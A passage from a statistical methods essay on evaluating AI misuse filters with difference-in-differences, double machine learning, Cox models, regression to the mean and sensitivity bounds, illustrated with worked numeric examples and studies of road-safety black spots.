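Δ is an account's change since the last period before adoption, and μ(X) is the predicted change without the filter. The weight w₁ is the same for all accounts in the cohort, and w₀ is proportional to q(X) / (1 − q(X)) for accounts still without the filter in period t. Each set of weights averages 1 over the whole sample. Ahrens and colleagues estimate μ and q with machine learning and cross-fitting, separately for each cohort and period.

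Suppose a wrong model is one that ignores past incidents:

| Model of changes, μ | Model of adoption, q | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | −6 |
| Wrong | Right | −6 |
| Right | Wrong | −6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.2 |

Only one of the two models has to be right for the estimate to be right, at least in large samples, but double robustness does not protect the estimate if parallel trends fails. If the accounts that get the safeguard early include more members of a forum where people trade jailbreaks, and no covariate captures this, both models can fit the data perfectly and the estimate will still be wrong.

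Double robustness does not generally extend to confidence intervals. Sant'Anna and Zhao show that the correct standard error depends on which of the two models is right, although they construct a version of the estimator that avoids this for simple models. With machine learning, if one model stays wrong as the sample grows, the bias shrinks only as fast as the other model's error, rather than as fast as the product of the two errors. That may be too slow for a valid interval.

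*Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (Sun, Xie and Zhang, 2026) uses the same term differently. Its estimator works if either parallel trends holds or a weighted combination of untreated groups would have matched the treated group's average. The estimator is Neyman orthogonal only under parallel trends. Otherwise, errors in the estimated group weights add to the uncertainty, so the paper uses a resampling method that is valid in both cases.

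### The event propensity

When the outcome is the time to a first incident, the Cox model has the same weakness as the simple method above. Errors in a flexible model of baseline risk carry over directly into the estimated hazard ratio. Meng and Bojinov correct this by subtracting a probability from each account's filter status, but it can't be the ordinary probability of having the filter.

Suppose 1,000 accounts have the same covariates, and the company's schedule has reached 600 of them by 1 June. Some accounts have since closed or already had a first incident.

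| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts by scheduled status | 600 | 400 |
| Still in the risk set | 450 | 200 |
| Hazard in June | 4% | 10% |
| Expected first incidents in June | 18 | 20 |

The ordinary probability is 600 / 1,000, or 60%. In the risk set, 69% of accounts have the filter. The event propensity is the share with the filter among accounts that have an incident at that moment, which is 18 / (18 + 20), or about 47%. The general formula is

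a(t, x) = R₁e^(η₁) / (R₁e^(η₁) + R₀e^(η₀))

R₁ and R₀ are the shares of accounts with covariates x that are in the risk set at time t with and without the filter, here 0.45 and 0.20. The terms e^(η₁) and e^(η₀) are the two groups' hazards relative to a common baseline, so only their ratio, here 4 to 10, matters.

A Cox model compares each account that has an incident with the average of the risk set, in which riskier accounts get more weight. The values left after subtracting a must therefore sum to zero under the same weights. These values are 1 − a for accounts with the filter and −a for the others. Weighted by expected incidents, they sum to 18(1 − a) − 20a, which is zero only if a is the event propensity, 18/38. With the ordinary propensity of 60%, the sum is −4.8. If the baseline model then overestimates the risk of these accounts by 10%, they get 10% too much weight, and because the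 sum isn't zero, this error biases the estimated effect. With the event propensity, the sum stays zero even when all these weights are 10% too large, so the error doesn't bias the estimate in this way.

An earlier method pools all accounts that have an incident at any time during follow-up. Meng and Bojinov explain that this pooling also gives the wrong centring in a staggered rollout, because the share of accounts with the filter changes over time. The error is small when the filter has little effect.

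Their procedure has these steps:

1. Divide the accounts into groups for cross-fitting and set one aside.
2. Among accounts in the other groups that had an incident, predict whether the filter was on at that moment, using the time and the covariates. This gives the event propensity.
3. On the same groups, fit a preliminary survival model for η₀ and η₁, and combine them into a risk score ν = aη₁ + (1 − a)η₀.
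4. In the group set aside, subtract each account's event propensity from its current filter status. To let the effect vary, multiply the result by chosen characteristics, such as account age.
5. At each incident, subtract the risk set's hazard-weighted average of these values from the value for the account that had the incident.
6. Repeat for every group, then find the effect β that makes all these differences sum to zero, holding the risk scores fixed. The hazard ratio is e^β if the effect is the same for everyone.

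The second step uses only accounts that had an incident, so a company with a million accounts and 300 first incidents has 300 observations for estimating the event propensity. If the company randomised the adoption dates, it would know the ordinary probability but not the event propensity, which also depends on how well the filter works.

If r_a is the size of the error in the event propensity and r_ν the error in the risk score, the error in β is of the order

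n^(−1/2) + r_a(r_a + r_ν)

The first term is ordinary sampling error. For confidence intervals to be valid, the second term has to shrink faster than the first, which means √n × r_a(r_a + r_ν) → 0. This holds if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The error in the event propensity, r_a, matters more because r_ν appears only multiplied by r_a. The second term is 0.0125 when r_a = 0.05 and r_ν = 0.20, but 0.05 when the two values are swapped.

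### Which covariates to include

The covariates should describe an account before the filter could have affected it.

| Covariate | Use it? |
|---|---|
| Language, country, account age and subscription tier at the start | Yes |
| Model available to the account at the start | Yes |
| Usage and incidents before the rollout | Yes |
| Usage after adoption | No |
| Bans, warnings or blocked requests after adoption | No |

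Suppose that without the filter, 400 of 1,000 accounts are heavy users, of whom 10% have an incident, and 600 are light users, of whom 2% do. In total, 52 accounts have an incident. The filter frustrates half of the heavy users, who become light users, and their risk falls to 2%. Now 200 accounts have a 10% risk and 800 have a 2% risk, so 36 accounts have an incident. The filter has cut incidents by 31%. But an analyst who adjusts for current usage will find a 10% risk among heavy users and a 2% risk among light users, with or without the filter, and conclude that it does nothing.

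Bans issued after adoption cause a similar problem, because they depend on both the filter and misuse. If the filter helps reviewers catch offenders, unbanned accounts with the filter are not comparable to unbanned accounts without it.

In *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data*, Habibnia, Maasoumi and Shah (2026) found that a study of a 2018 American law relaxing bank regulation had adjusted for measures that the law may itself have changed. These included dividends and deposit funding, measured in the same quarter as the outcome. For their doubly robust estimates, they used averages from before the law instead.

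They also caution that adding past outcomes changes the parallel-trends assumption. If the company adjusts for past incidents, it assumes that accounts with the same incident history would have followed the same trend without the filter. This assumption needs its own justification, especially if the company used recent incidents to choose which accounts got the filter.

Covariates that change during the rollout create a harder problem. Suppose the company gives the filter in May to accounts that were busy in April. April usage then affects adoption and should be in the model. But for accounts that got the filter in March, April usage is partly a result of the filter. Including it removes some of the filter's effect from the estimate, while leaving it out makes the May adopters look riskier because the model doesn't account for their higher usage.

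Meng and Bojinov's method uses only covariates from the start of the study and does not handle this feedback. They mention other approaches that do, including some that analyse the data as a series of separate trials. Cohort-by-cohort difference-in-differences avoids part of the problem, because it can compare May adopters with later ones using data from April, when neither group had the filter.

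### Few products and no overlap

Double machine learning doesn't solve the problem of having few products. If the company assigns the filter by product, account-level covariates can't separate the filter's effect from that of a jailbreak that spreads through the product at the same time. The bank study had 1,820 quarterly observations, but Habibnia and colleagues treated its 91 banks as the sample and kept each bank's records together in cross-fitting. Sun and colleagues' theory allows a few groups with many people in each, but only if one of its assumptions about the groups holds.

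Like the Cox model, the method needs similar accounts both with and without the filter. If the whole north gets the filter on one day and the survival model includes region, every account's filter status minus its event propensity is zero, which leaves no variation for estimating an effect.

Leaving region out of the model makes the probabilities look reasonable but doesn't make the regions comparable. The bank study had the same problem because the law divided banks by size. Adjusting for the exact size category would have removed all overlap. Without that adjustment, the estimate relied on the assumption that the other covariates captured any size-related differences in how banks would have grown.

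Near-failures of overlap are harder to notice. A comparison account with a 50% probability of being in the treated cohort gets a weight of 1, while one with a 99% probability gets 99. In one version of the bank analysis, a single comparison bank typically had about 87% of the total comparison weight. A company should report the largest weights along with its estimate.

The partially linear method is less sensitive to accounts that were almost certain to have the filter or almost certain not to, because it weights each account by p(1 − p), where p is its probability of having the filter. The weight is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at p = 99%. If the filter works better for some accounts than others, the estimate mainly reflects its effect on accounts with p near 50%, which may not be the accounts the company most wants to protect.

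Different machine learning models can give similar estimates even when the comparison is unfair. In the bank study, replacing linear regression with a random forest changed the estimate only from 0.0193 to 0.0181, but excluding banks that had moved between size categories reduced the linear estimate to 0.0122.

### How strong an omitted cause would have to be

The company can't adjust for a cause that nobody measured, but it can calculate how much omitting such a cause could bias the estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) compares the actual "short" analysis with an imaginary "long" one that includes the missing cause. A Riesz representation is a way of writing the effect as a weighted average of outcomes. In the doubly robust formula above, the weights are w₁ − w₀. Omitting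 a cause biases the estimate if including it would change both these weights and the predicted outcomes.

The largest possible bias is

S × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in outcome changes that the omitted cause would explain. R²_D is how much the omitted cause would help explain who gets the filter, as a share of the variation in the long analysis's weights. The data determine S, which is larger when outcomes are hard to predict or some weights are extreme. The same omitted cause can therefore bias the estimate more when overlap is poor.

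Suppose the estimate is −6 incidents per 1,000 accounts and S is 40. If membership of a jailbreak forum would explain 5% of each, the bias could be as large as

40 × √(0.05 × 0.05 / 0.95) = 2.1

The effect would then lie between about −8.1 and −3.9, before allowing for sampling error. The omitted cause would have to explain about 14% of both to bring the estimate to zero. This figure is called the robustness value.

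Whether 14% is a lot depends on the setting, so Bach and colleagues suggest comparing it with a covariate the company did measure. For example, the analyst can remove past incidents from the models and calculate how much they had explained. If they had explained 4% of the outcome changes and 6% of the weights, an omitted cause would have to be more than twice as strong as past incidents to eliminate the effect. That would be reassuring if past incidents were the best predictor of misuse, but less so if the company had chosen the early accounts using a risk score the analyst never saw.

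For staggered rollouts, the same calculation applies to each cohort and period. The usual check on periods before adoption also helps, because an apparent effect in those months gives a rough idea of how strong an omitted cause might be, although the cause may become stronger or weaker after the rollout.

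## When rollouts follow incident spikes or are expected in advance

Companies often add a safeguard because incidents spiked the previous month, and they often announce it before switching it on. In both cases, the months just before adoption are a poor guide to what would have happened without the safeguard.

### A useless filter that seems to work

Suppose a product averages 10 incidents a month. The monthly counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for separate events that occur at a steady rate. The company adds a filter after the first month with 15 or more incidents, and the filter has no effect. Each month has an 8.3% chance of reaching 15, so chance alone leads the company to add the filter after 12 months on average.

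The average count in the trigger month follows from a property of the Poisson distribution. If p(k) is the probability of k incidents and λ is the mean, then

k × p(k) = λ × p(k − 1)

Adding this up over all counts N of 15 or more, and dividing by the probability of such a count, gives

E[N | N ≥ 15] = λ × P(N ≥ 14) / P(N ≥ 15) = 10 × 0.1355 / 0.0835 = 16.2

The next month's count does not depend on this one, so it averages 10, and incidents appear to fall by 38%. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high count tends to be followed by a more ordinary one without any intervention.

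Leaving out the trigger month creates the opposite error. Every earlier month had 14 incidents or fewer, so those months average

E[N | N ≤ 14] = λ × P(N ≤ 13) / P(N ≤ 14) = 10 × 0.8645 / 0.9165 = 9.4

Compared with these quiet months, the useless filter appears to raise incidents by 6%.

The two errors cancel if the company has many such products, follows each one until it triggers, and divides their total incidents by their total months, which gives a baseline of exactly 10. But if the company first averages each product's history and then averages the results, the baseline is about 11, and the filter seems to cut incidents by 9%. Products that triggered early have short histories, so their spikes get too much weight.

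An ordinary comparison group does not solve the problem. A similar product that the company never considered for the filter averages 10 in both months, so difference-in-differences gives (10 − 16.2) − (10 − 10) = −6.2. The same problem arises wherever a bad record leads to treatment. J-PAL's *Regression to the mean* gives the example of a care programme for patients who had been in hospital at least twice in six months. A company that restricts accounts after several flagged conversations selects accounts in much the same way.

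### When the spike has a cause

Some real spikes have causes other than chance. A new jailbreak may raise misuse permanently, or a viral post may cause a burst that dies away within days. Suppose now that the filter cuts incidents by 30%. The table gives average monthly counts for three kinds of spike. In the second row, misuse doubles halfway through the trigger month and stays high.

| Cause | Quiet months | Trigger month | Next month, no filter | Next month, filter | Change from trigger month | Change from quiet months |
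|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.4 | 16.2 | 10 | 7 | −57% | −26% |
| Lasting rise | 10 | 15 | 20 | 14 | −7% | +40% |
| Short burst | 10 | 20 | 10 | 7 | −65% | −30% |

If the rise in incidents lasts, both baselines understate the filter's benefit, and using the quiet months makes a useful filter look harmful. If the rise is a burst, using the quiet months gives the right estimate, while using the trigger month gives one more than twice the true benefit. The company therefore needs to know why incidents rose before it can choose a baseline, and it can rarely work that out from monthly totals alone. The content of the incidents may help, because the rise is unlikely to go away by itself if most of them use one new technique that still works.

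Labour economists encountered this problem in 1978, when Orley Ashenfelter observed that the earnings of people who joined job training programmes fell just before they enrolled, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* recounts. Some of these people's earnings would have recovered without training, and in a comparison with the year before enrolment, that recovery would be mistaken for a benefit of the training. The paper models a programme that selects workers with low earnings in one period, and assumes that a share ρ of any temporary change in earnings carries over to the next period.

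The same model works for misuse. If a spike lifts incidents by s above normal, the excess is ρs a month later and ρ²s the month after that. A filter with no effect that starts right after the spike appears to change incidents by −(1 − ρ)s. If the company waits a month and uses that month as its baseline, the error is −ρ(1 − ρ)s. If the excess starts at 8 incidents and halves each month, the errors are −4 and −2 incidents. After the wait, the error is zero if the excess vanishes within a month (ρ = 0) or never fades (ρ = 1), but for values in between, waiting removes only part of the error.

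### Accident black spots

Road safety researchers have measured regression to the mean directly, because governments often select dangerous junctions years before they rebuild them. In Flanders, the government chose "black spots" that had at least three injury crashes in 1997–1999 and a severity score of at least 15, counting 1 for each slight injury, 3 for each serious injury and 5 for each death. No rebuilding took place before 2003, so it could not have caused any unusual improvement in 2000–2002.

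De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues compared the two periods at the intersections with the most crashes (*The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*).

| | Injury crashes | Severe crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 169 | 143 |
| Change without adjustment | −13% | −36% |
| Change relative to other regional-road intersections | −5% | −21% |
| Change after also correcting for regression to the mean | +3% | +11% |

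The 5% fall was just short of statistical significance, and neither of the increases in the last row was significant. The paper's headline estimates of regression to the mean are larger, almost 9% for injury crashes and 37% for severe ones, because they average the intersections differently. Both sets of figures show a much larger effect for severe crashes, which are rarer, so chance accounts for more of the variation in their counts. At intersections with two or more severe crashes a year, regression to the mean accounted for a fall of 54%. Serious misuse incidents in a single product are also rare, so they are likely to behave more like severe crashes than minor ones.

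Three years of data did not eliminate regression to the mean, although an earlier study had concluded that three would be enough. De Pauw and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 216 British traffic cameras, in which regression to the mean explained a quarter of the fall in injury crashes and three fifths of the fall in fatal and serious ones.

The correction in the last row of the table is called empirical Bayes. It replaces a unit's count before treatment with a mixture of that count and the average for similar units:

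expected count = w × average for similar units + (1 − w) × own count

In a simple version, the weight on the average is w = m / (m + v), where m is the average count and v is the variance of the units' true long-run rates. If products average 10 incidents a month and v is also 10, then w is ½, and for a product with 16 incidents this month, the expected count next month is 13. If all products have the same long-run rate, v is 0 and the expected count is 10. De Pauw and colleagues predicted the average from the traffic on the two roads. A company could instead use the number of conversations and the type of product.

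Empirical Bayes works when the spike is due to chance and the company has enough similar products to estimate w. It assumes each product's long-run rate has not changed, so it would wrongly shrink a lasting rise caused by a new jailbreak.

Another remedy is to delay treatment after selecting the units and use the delay as the baseline, as in the waiting-month example above. Few companies would delay a safeguard on a dangerous product just to improve a study, but building and testing a filter often takes weeks anyway. If a chance spike prompted the rollout, those weeks are a fair baseline, as long as the company does not speed up or cancel the launch because of what happens during them.

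### Why a flat earlier trend is weak evidence

When incidents are few, the usual test for parallel trends before adoption has little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose a treated and a comparison product each average about 10 incidents a month. Comparing their changes from one month to the next involves four counts, so the estimated difference has a standard error of √40, or 6.3. If misuse were growing by 3 incidents a month more in the treated product, the test would detect it only about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference in growth would have to be about 18 incidents a month.

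A longer history helps detect steady trends, but not a spike in the last month. With 12 months of data, a test for a straight-line difference would almost always detect an extra 3 incidents a month. In the Poisson example, however, the quiet months have no trend, and the only warning is the final jump from 9.4 to 16.2. A test of that jump against one comparison product would detect it about 15% of the time, so the analyst would usually report a 38% reduction from a useless filter.

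Passing the test can even make the estimate worse. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) cites the econometrician Jonathan Roth's 2022 finding that testing for parallel trends first distorts the inference that follows. One reason is that the last month before adoption is both the end of the earlier trend and the baseline. If misuse is growing faster in the treated product than in the comparison products, the treated product is more likely to pass when misuse in that month was low by chance. The low baseline makes the increase after adoption look even larger.

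### Matching on past incidents

One fix is to choose comparison products with the same recent incident counts as the treated ones, but whether this helps depends on why the treated products got the filter.

Comparing products with the same incident count works in the Poisson example. If another product from the same population also had 16 incidents but didn't get the filter, both should return to 10, so the comparison shows no effect.

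Now suppose a northern law makes the company add a useless filter to every northern product. Northern products average 20 incidents a month and southern ones average 10, and neither average is changing. Plain difference-in-differences correctly gives zero. But an analyst concerned about the gap might match each northern product to a southern one with the same count last month. Those southern products also averaged 20 that month, but if half of their excess over 10 was chance, they fall back to 15 while the northern products stay at 20. The filter then seems to have added 5 incidents a month.

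Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield described this bias in 2018, but Andrew Ryan pointed to results in which matching reduced bias. Garrido, a health services researcher, explains that the two sides had simulated different ways of assigning treatment. Matching on past outcomes can reduce bias when treated and comparison units come from the same population and past outcomes determine who gets treated. It can add bias when the groups come from different populations, as they do when a policy covers a whole region.

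Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, worked out how much bias each approach has when a hidden, stable trait affects the outcome. For a product, the trait might be its popularity with people who trade jailbreaks. Let δ be the difference in the average trait between treated and comparison products, and let β₀ and β₁ be the strength of its influence on incidents before and after adoption. The reliability r is the share of the variation in past counts, within the comparison group, that the trait explains. The rest is noise. Without other covariates, the biases are

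difference-in-differences: (β₁ − β₀) × δ

after matching on past counts: β₁ × δ × (1 − r)

In the example of the northern law, β₀ = β₁ = 1, δ = 10 and r = ½, so the bias is 0 for difference-in-differences and 5 for matching. If the trait's influence instead grows from 0.8 to 1, the bias of difference-in-differences is 2, and matching is better only if r is above 0.8. In general, matching does at least as well as difference-in-differences when r ≥ 1 − |1 − s|, where s = β₀ / β₁.

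Monthly counts of rare incidents have low reliability because much of their variation is chance. Matching on an average of several months improves reliability. If the variance of the products' long-run monthly rates equals their mean, the reliability r is ½ for one month's count and 12/13, or 92%, for a 12-month average.

Ham and Miratrix applied their results to a study of Missouri schools that had lost their principals. Test scores at those schools were already falling before the principals left, and matching on past scores probably made the estimate more credible. But Ham and Miratrix assume that units enter treatment because of stable traits and leave selection on chance deviations to future work, so their results don't cover a company that rolls out a safeguard in response to one bad month.

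A parallel-trends test on the matched sample does not reliably show whether matching succeeded, according to *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019), which recommends reporting both the matched and unmatched estimates. *Impact of Regression to the Mean on the Synthetic Control Method* (2020) showed that synthetic controls, which match a weighted mixture of units to the treated one, can also introduce regression to the mean.

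### Replacing parallel trends with incident history

Matching on past incidents also changes the assumption behind the estimate. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* explains that the estimate then assumes treatment is independent of potential outcomes, given past outcomes. Here, this means that among products with the same incident history, those that got the filter would have had the same future incidents without it as those that didn't get it.

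This assumption is believable if the company decided from the incident counts and from things unrelated to misuse, such as which engineers were free. It fails if staff also knew something that the counts don't show, such as a popular forum thread about breaking one of the products. The two assumptions can give very different answers. After a chance spike to 16 incidents, parallel trends predicts another 16 next month if the comparison products' counts don't change, while the incident history of similar products predicts 10.

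If a strict trigger gives the filter immediately to every product with 15 or more incidents, no untreated product has the same history as a treated one. The company can still compare products just above and just below the trigger, a method called regression discontinuity. A product with 14 incidents and one with 15 are probably much alike, and in the Poisson example both would average 10 incidents the next month without a filter.

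If 1,000 such products all faced the rule in the same month, about 52 would have exactly 14 incidents and 35 would have exactly 15. A filter that cut incidents by 30% would produce a difference of 3 incidents per product between the two groups the next month, with a standard error of about 0.6. When products differ in their long-run rates, those with 15 incidents will be slightly riskier on average, so analysts fit a line on each side of the trigger and compare the two lines at the trigger.

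Few companies have 1,000 products, but many have enough accounts to study a rule such as "block the image tool after three flagged requests". The method needs a written rule that staff follow. If reviewers can reclassify an incident to keep a favourite product at 14 incidents, just below the trigger, the products on the two sides are no longer alike. The estimate also applies only near the trigger, so it is little help in predicting how the filter would work on a product with 40 incidents.

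### Units that spiked but had to wait

When several products meet the trigger but the company can't treat them all at once, those still waiting make a good comparison group. They went through the same selection, so they should regress to the mean by a similar amount. The comparison also accounts for lasting rises and short bursts in incidents if the same cause affected both groups.

In *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues compared 134 intersections rebuilt under the Flemish programme in 2004–2007 with 211 that had met the same criteria but were still waiting at the end of 2008. They excluded the selection years, 1997–1999, and used empirical Bayes as a further correction. Injury crashes fell by 24% and severe crashes by 40% relative to the waiting intersections. With all crashes in Flanders as the comparison, the reductions were 27% and 52%.

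It was unclear whether the government had rebuilt the intersections in a particular order. The rebuilt intersections were similar to the comparison group in most respects, but more often had a 90 km/h speed limit and a median on the main road. A company might likewise add a safeguard first to the product it expects to get worse and delay it for the one whose spike seems to be fading. The product without the safeguard would then improve more on its own, and the estimate would understate the benefit. Choosing the rollout order at random prevents this bias.

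The choice of comparison can change whether a type of intervention appears to work. De Pauw and colleagues describe Rune Elvik's review of 36 road safety studies of black spots. Studies with no controls for other influences reported 50–90% fewer accidents, while those that allowed for general trends, regression to the mean and the migration of accidents to other sites found no statistically significant effect.

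### When people know a safeguard is coming

A rush of misuse before adoption inflates the estimated benefit, as in the earlier January example. Using an earlier baseline can correct this, but it has a drawback. Suppose the company announces on 1 May that the northern chat app will get a filter on 1 June, and users rush to misuse the app before then. The table shows incidents per 100,000 conversations.

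| | March | April | May (announced) | June (filter on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 28 | 31 | 38 | 27 |
| South | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| North minus south | 8 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

Without the announcement or the filter, the northern rate would have been 32 in May and 33 in June. The rush therefore added 6 in May, and the filter's true effect in June is 27 − 33 = −6. With May as the baseline, the estimate is 4 − 16 = −12, twice the true effect.

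April is a better baseline because nobody knew about the filter then, and it gives the right answer, 4 − 10 = −6. But using it requires the regions to follow parallel trends over two months instead of one. An even earlier baseline is riskier. The gap between north and south grew by 2 from March to April for unrelated reasons, so a March baseline gives 4 − 8 = −4. The analyst should use the latest baseline that predates the rush.

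An April baseline also shows the increase in incidents caused by the announcement. The filter prevented 6 incidents per 100,000 conversations in June, but the rush had added 6 in May. If both months had the same number of conversations, the policy had produced no net reduction in incidents by the end of June. Some of the June reduction may also come from users who moved their misuse from June to May.

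Staff can react early too. If reviewers start banning more accounts in May because they know the new policy is coming, the northern rate might fall to 29 instead of rising to 38. The May baseline would then give 4 − 7 = −3, half the true effect.

Companies and governments often announce restrictions after a public outcry, so a spike in incidents can coincide with a reaction to the announcement. The restrictions on xAI's chatbot Grok, for example, followed an outcry over sexualised images made with it. Users and platforms may also change their behaviour well before a rule applies. Outcomes had begun to diverge before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law on intimate images shared without consent.

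An analyst can't always tell from monthly data whether a rise is a rush that followed the announcement or a jailbreak that prompted it. Suppose the northern rise in May came from a new jailbreak that would have kept the rate 6 higher in June as well. The rate without the filter would then have been 39, and the true effect would be −12, which matches the estimate from the May baseline. So the table is consistent with an effect of −6 or −12. Daily records would help, because a rush should begin after the announcement, while a jailbreak that prompted the announcement should appear before it.

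### When the recorded date is wrong

Software companies often release a feature to a small share of users first. Suppose the official date is 1 June, but a quarter of northern accounts already had the filter throughout May, and there was no rush. The filter would have lowered the May rate from 32 to 30.5, and the estimate for June would be (27 − 30.5) − (23 − 22) = −4.5. If the company knows what share of accounts changed status in June, and the effect is the same for everyone, it can recover the true effect by dividing the estimate by that share: −4.5 / 0.75 = −6. Recording the first day the filter ran on each account would be safer.

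In a staggered rollout, wrong dates also contaminate the comparison group. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* shows that this biases both the usual regression, even if the treatment has the same effect everywhere, and methods designed for varying effects. The paper's corrected estimators use only groups unaffected by the errors as comparisons, so the analyst has to know when the errors began and how many units they involved.

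The paper suggests testing this in two steps. The analyst first checks whether groups that have not yet adopted follow the same trend as groups that never adopt. If they do, the analyst then compares groups about to adopt with groups that will adopt later. A difference that appears only in the second step suggests early treatment or anticipation.

The paper's example is a computer-based exam system that Indonesian schools adopted voluntarily between 2015 and 2019 to prevent cheating. Some schools, an estimated 15% or so in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019, seem to have limited cheating before they adopted it. The tests also showed that at least one cohort's trend had diverged just before the anticipation period, so some of the early change may have had another cause.

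If a company that has lost its release records dated its filter to the first month in which incidents dropped, it would be almost certain to find an effect, even if the filter were useless. The same paper mentions a study of death-penalty reform that inferred dates in a similar way. It dated each reform to the first year with no death sentences, although the law may have changed earlier.

### Putting limits on the error

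An analyst can ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail to change the conclusion, rather than decide whether it holds. The econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a widely used method for this in 2023. In its leading version, which *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes, the analyst assumes that the violation after adoption is at most M times the largest one before it. M = 0 means parallel trends holds exactly, and M = 1 means trends diverge no more after adoption than they did before.

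In the Poisson example, the average estimate is −6.2, and the largest earlier divergence is the jump of 6.8 into the trigger month. With M = 1, the effect lies between −6.2 − 6.8 = −13.0 and −6.2 + 6.8 = +0.6. This range includes zero, the true effect, so the analyst would correctly conclude that the filter may have done nothing. If the analyst removes the trigger month from the data, the earlier trend looks perfectly flat and the range shrinks to a single wrong value, +0.6, so the trigger month should stay in.

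Another version limits how sharply the trend can bend. When that limit, M, is 0, it extends the earlier trend in a straight line, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains. This suits a steady difference in growth but works badly after a spike. Extending a rise from 9.4 to 16.2 would predict 23 incidents the next month, so the useless filter would seem to have prevented 13.

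These examples use averages and ignore sampling error. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* points out that, with real data, the method's confidence sets tend to be wider when the earlier trends are uncertain. This is a clear advantage over the usual test, which is easier to pass when the data are noisy.

A conclusion's breakdown value is the largest M at which it still holds. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which studied Google and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for the effect on daily comments and 0.50 for the effect on the number of people commenting each day. A later divergence a third as large as the biggest earlier one would make the result for daily comments statistically insignificant.

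Rambachan and Roth's method assumes no anticipation, so it treats a rush before adoption as a violation of parallel trends. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* allows for both problems. It starts from the identity

true effect = θ + φ − δ

θ is the difference-in-differences estimate, φ is the effect of anticipation on the baseline period, and δ is the violation of parallel trends from the baseline to the period after adoption. In the example of the May rush, θ = −12, φ = 6 and δ = 0, which gives −6.

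The company doesn't know φ or δ, but it can use the announcement date to limit them:

1. Before the announcement, nobody could react to it, so the change of 2 in the gap from March to April must be a violation of parallel trends.
2. Assume that the violation from April to May was no larger than 2 in either direction. The gap grew by 6 in May, so the rush added between 4 and 8.
3. With M = 1, the violation from May to June is also at most 2 in either direction.
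4. The lowest possible effect is −12 + 4 − 2 = −10, and the highest is −12 + 8 + 2 = −2.

The interval from −10 to −2 is centred on the true effect of −6. Rambachan and Roth's method would count the whole change of 6 in May as a violation and give an interval from −18 to −6. Allowing for a second problem narrows the interval here because the company has evidence that a rush took place. If the company had allowed for any rush from 0 to 8, the interval would have been −18 to −2.

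The intervals widen for later months because each month can add a new violation. Three months after adoption, the allowance for violations is three times as large as it is after one month. For staggered rollouts, the paper applies the same calculation to each cohort, comparing it with units that never get the treatment.

The paper applies this approach to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drug coverage to the American public health insurance programme for older people. Congress passed the law in December 2003, but the coverage did not begin until January 2006, so people had a reason to delay buying drugs. The analysis compares people aged 65–70 with people aged 60–64. If nobody had anticipated the coverage, the conclusion that it raised drug spending in 2006 would have a breakdown value of 1.97. When the analysis uses the years before the announcement to estimate how much people delayed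 their purchases, the value falls to between about 1 and 1.6.

The paper's second example is a New York school funding reform that followed years of litigation and had no clear announcement date. The conclusion is that the reform closed at most 0.1 private schools near each public school that gained funding. That conclusion has a breakdown value of about 1.3 without anticipation, but only 0.52 if up to 30% of the effect could have come early.

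## How the estimators perform in simulations and applications

Nobody knows the true effect of a real safeguard, so a wrong estimate is hard to spot. In a simulation, researchers choose the true effect, generate data from it and check whether a method recovers it. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* did this for repeated outcomes such as incident rates. For the time to a first incident, the most relevant simulations come from the papers that proposed the methods, and the simulated data tend to suit those methods.

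### Cox regression and the orthogonal method

Meng and Bojinov compared ordinary Cox regression, with correct adoption dates, to their double machine learning version (the orthogonal method below). They simulated 200 to 2,000 units, with 1,000 repetitions for each sample size. Each unit had three random characteristics that changed how the treatment affected it. Two of them also made it adopt earlier, as if a company gave a filter to heavy users first.

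In the simple version, the logarithm of the baseline hazard is a weighted sum of the three characteristics. In the complex version, units with two characteristics well above a threshold have a hazard about 95% lower than other units, whose hazards are all about the same. Misuse would follow a similar pattern if accounts were low-risk only when they were both old and paid. Both methods then used a flexible model with curves and interactions that could not fully reproduce the steep drop.

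The table gives the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, so lower is better. Coverage, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value, is in parentheses and should be about 95%.

| Units | Simple risk, Cox | Simple risk, orthogonal | Complex risk, Cox | Complex risk, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.230 (93%) | 0.881 (93%) | 0.377 (92%) | 2.134 (86%) |
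| 500 | 0.078 (95%) | 0.164 (95%) | 0.164 (85%) | 0.282 (92%) |
| 1,000 | 0.034 (96%) | 0.065 (95%) | 0.112 (75%) | 0.098 (93%) |
| 2,000 | 0.018 (94%) | 0.030 (95%) | 0.095 (54%) | 0.043 (93%) |

Cox regression is more accurate at every sample size when baseline risk is simple, because the orthogonal method has to estimate an extra model that doesn't improve its results. When baseline risk is complex, the orthogonal method becomes more accurate than Cox at about 1,000 units and has less than half its error at 2,000. The Cox intervals also become less reliable as the sample grows, because they narrow around a biased estimate.

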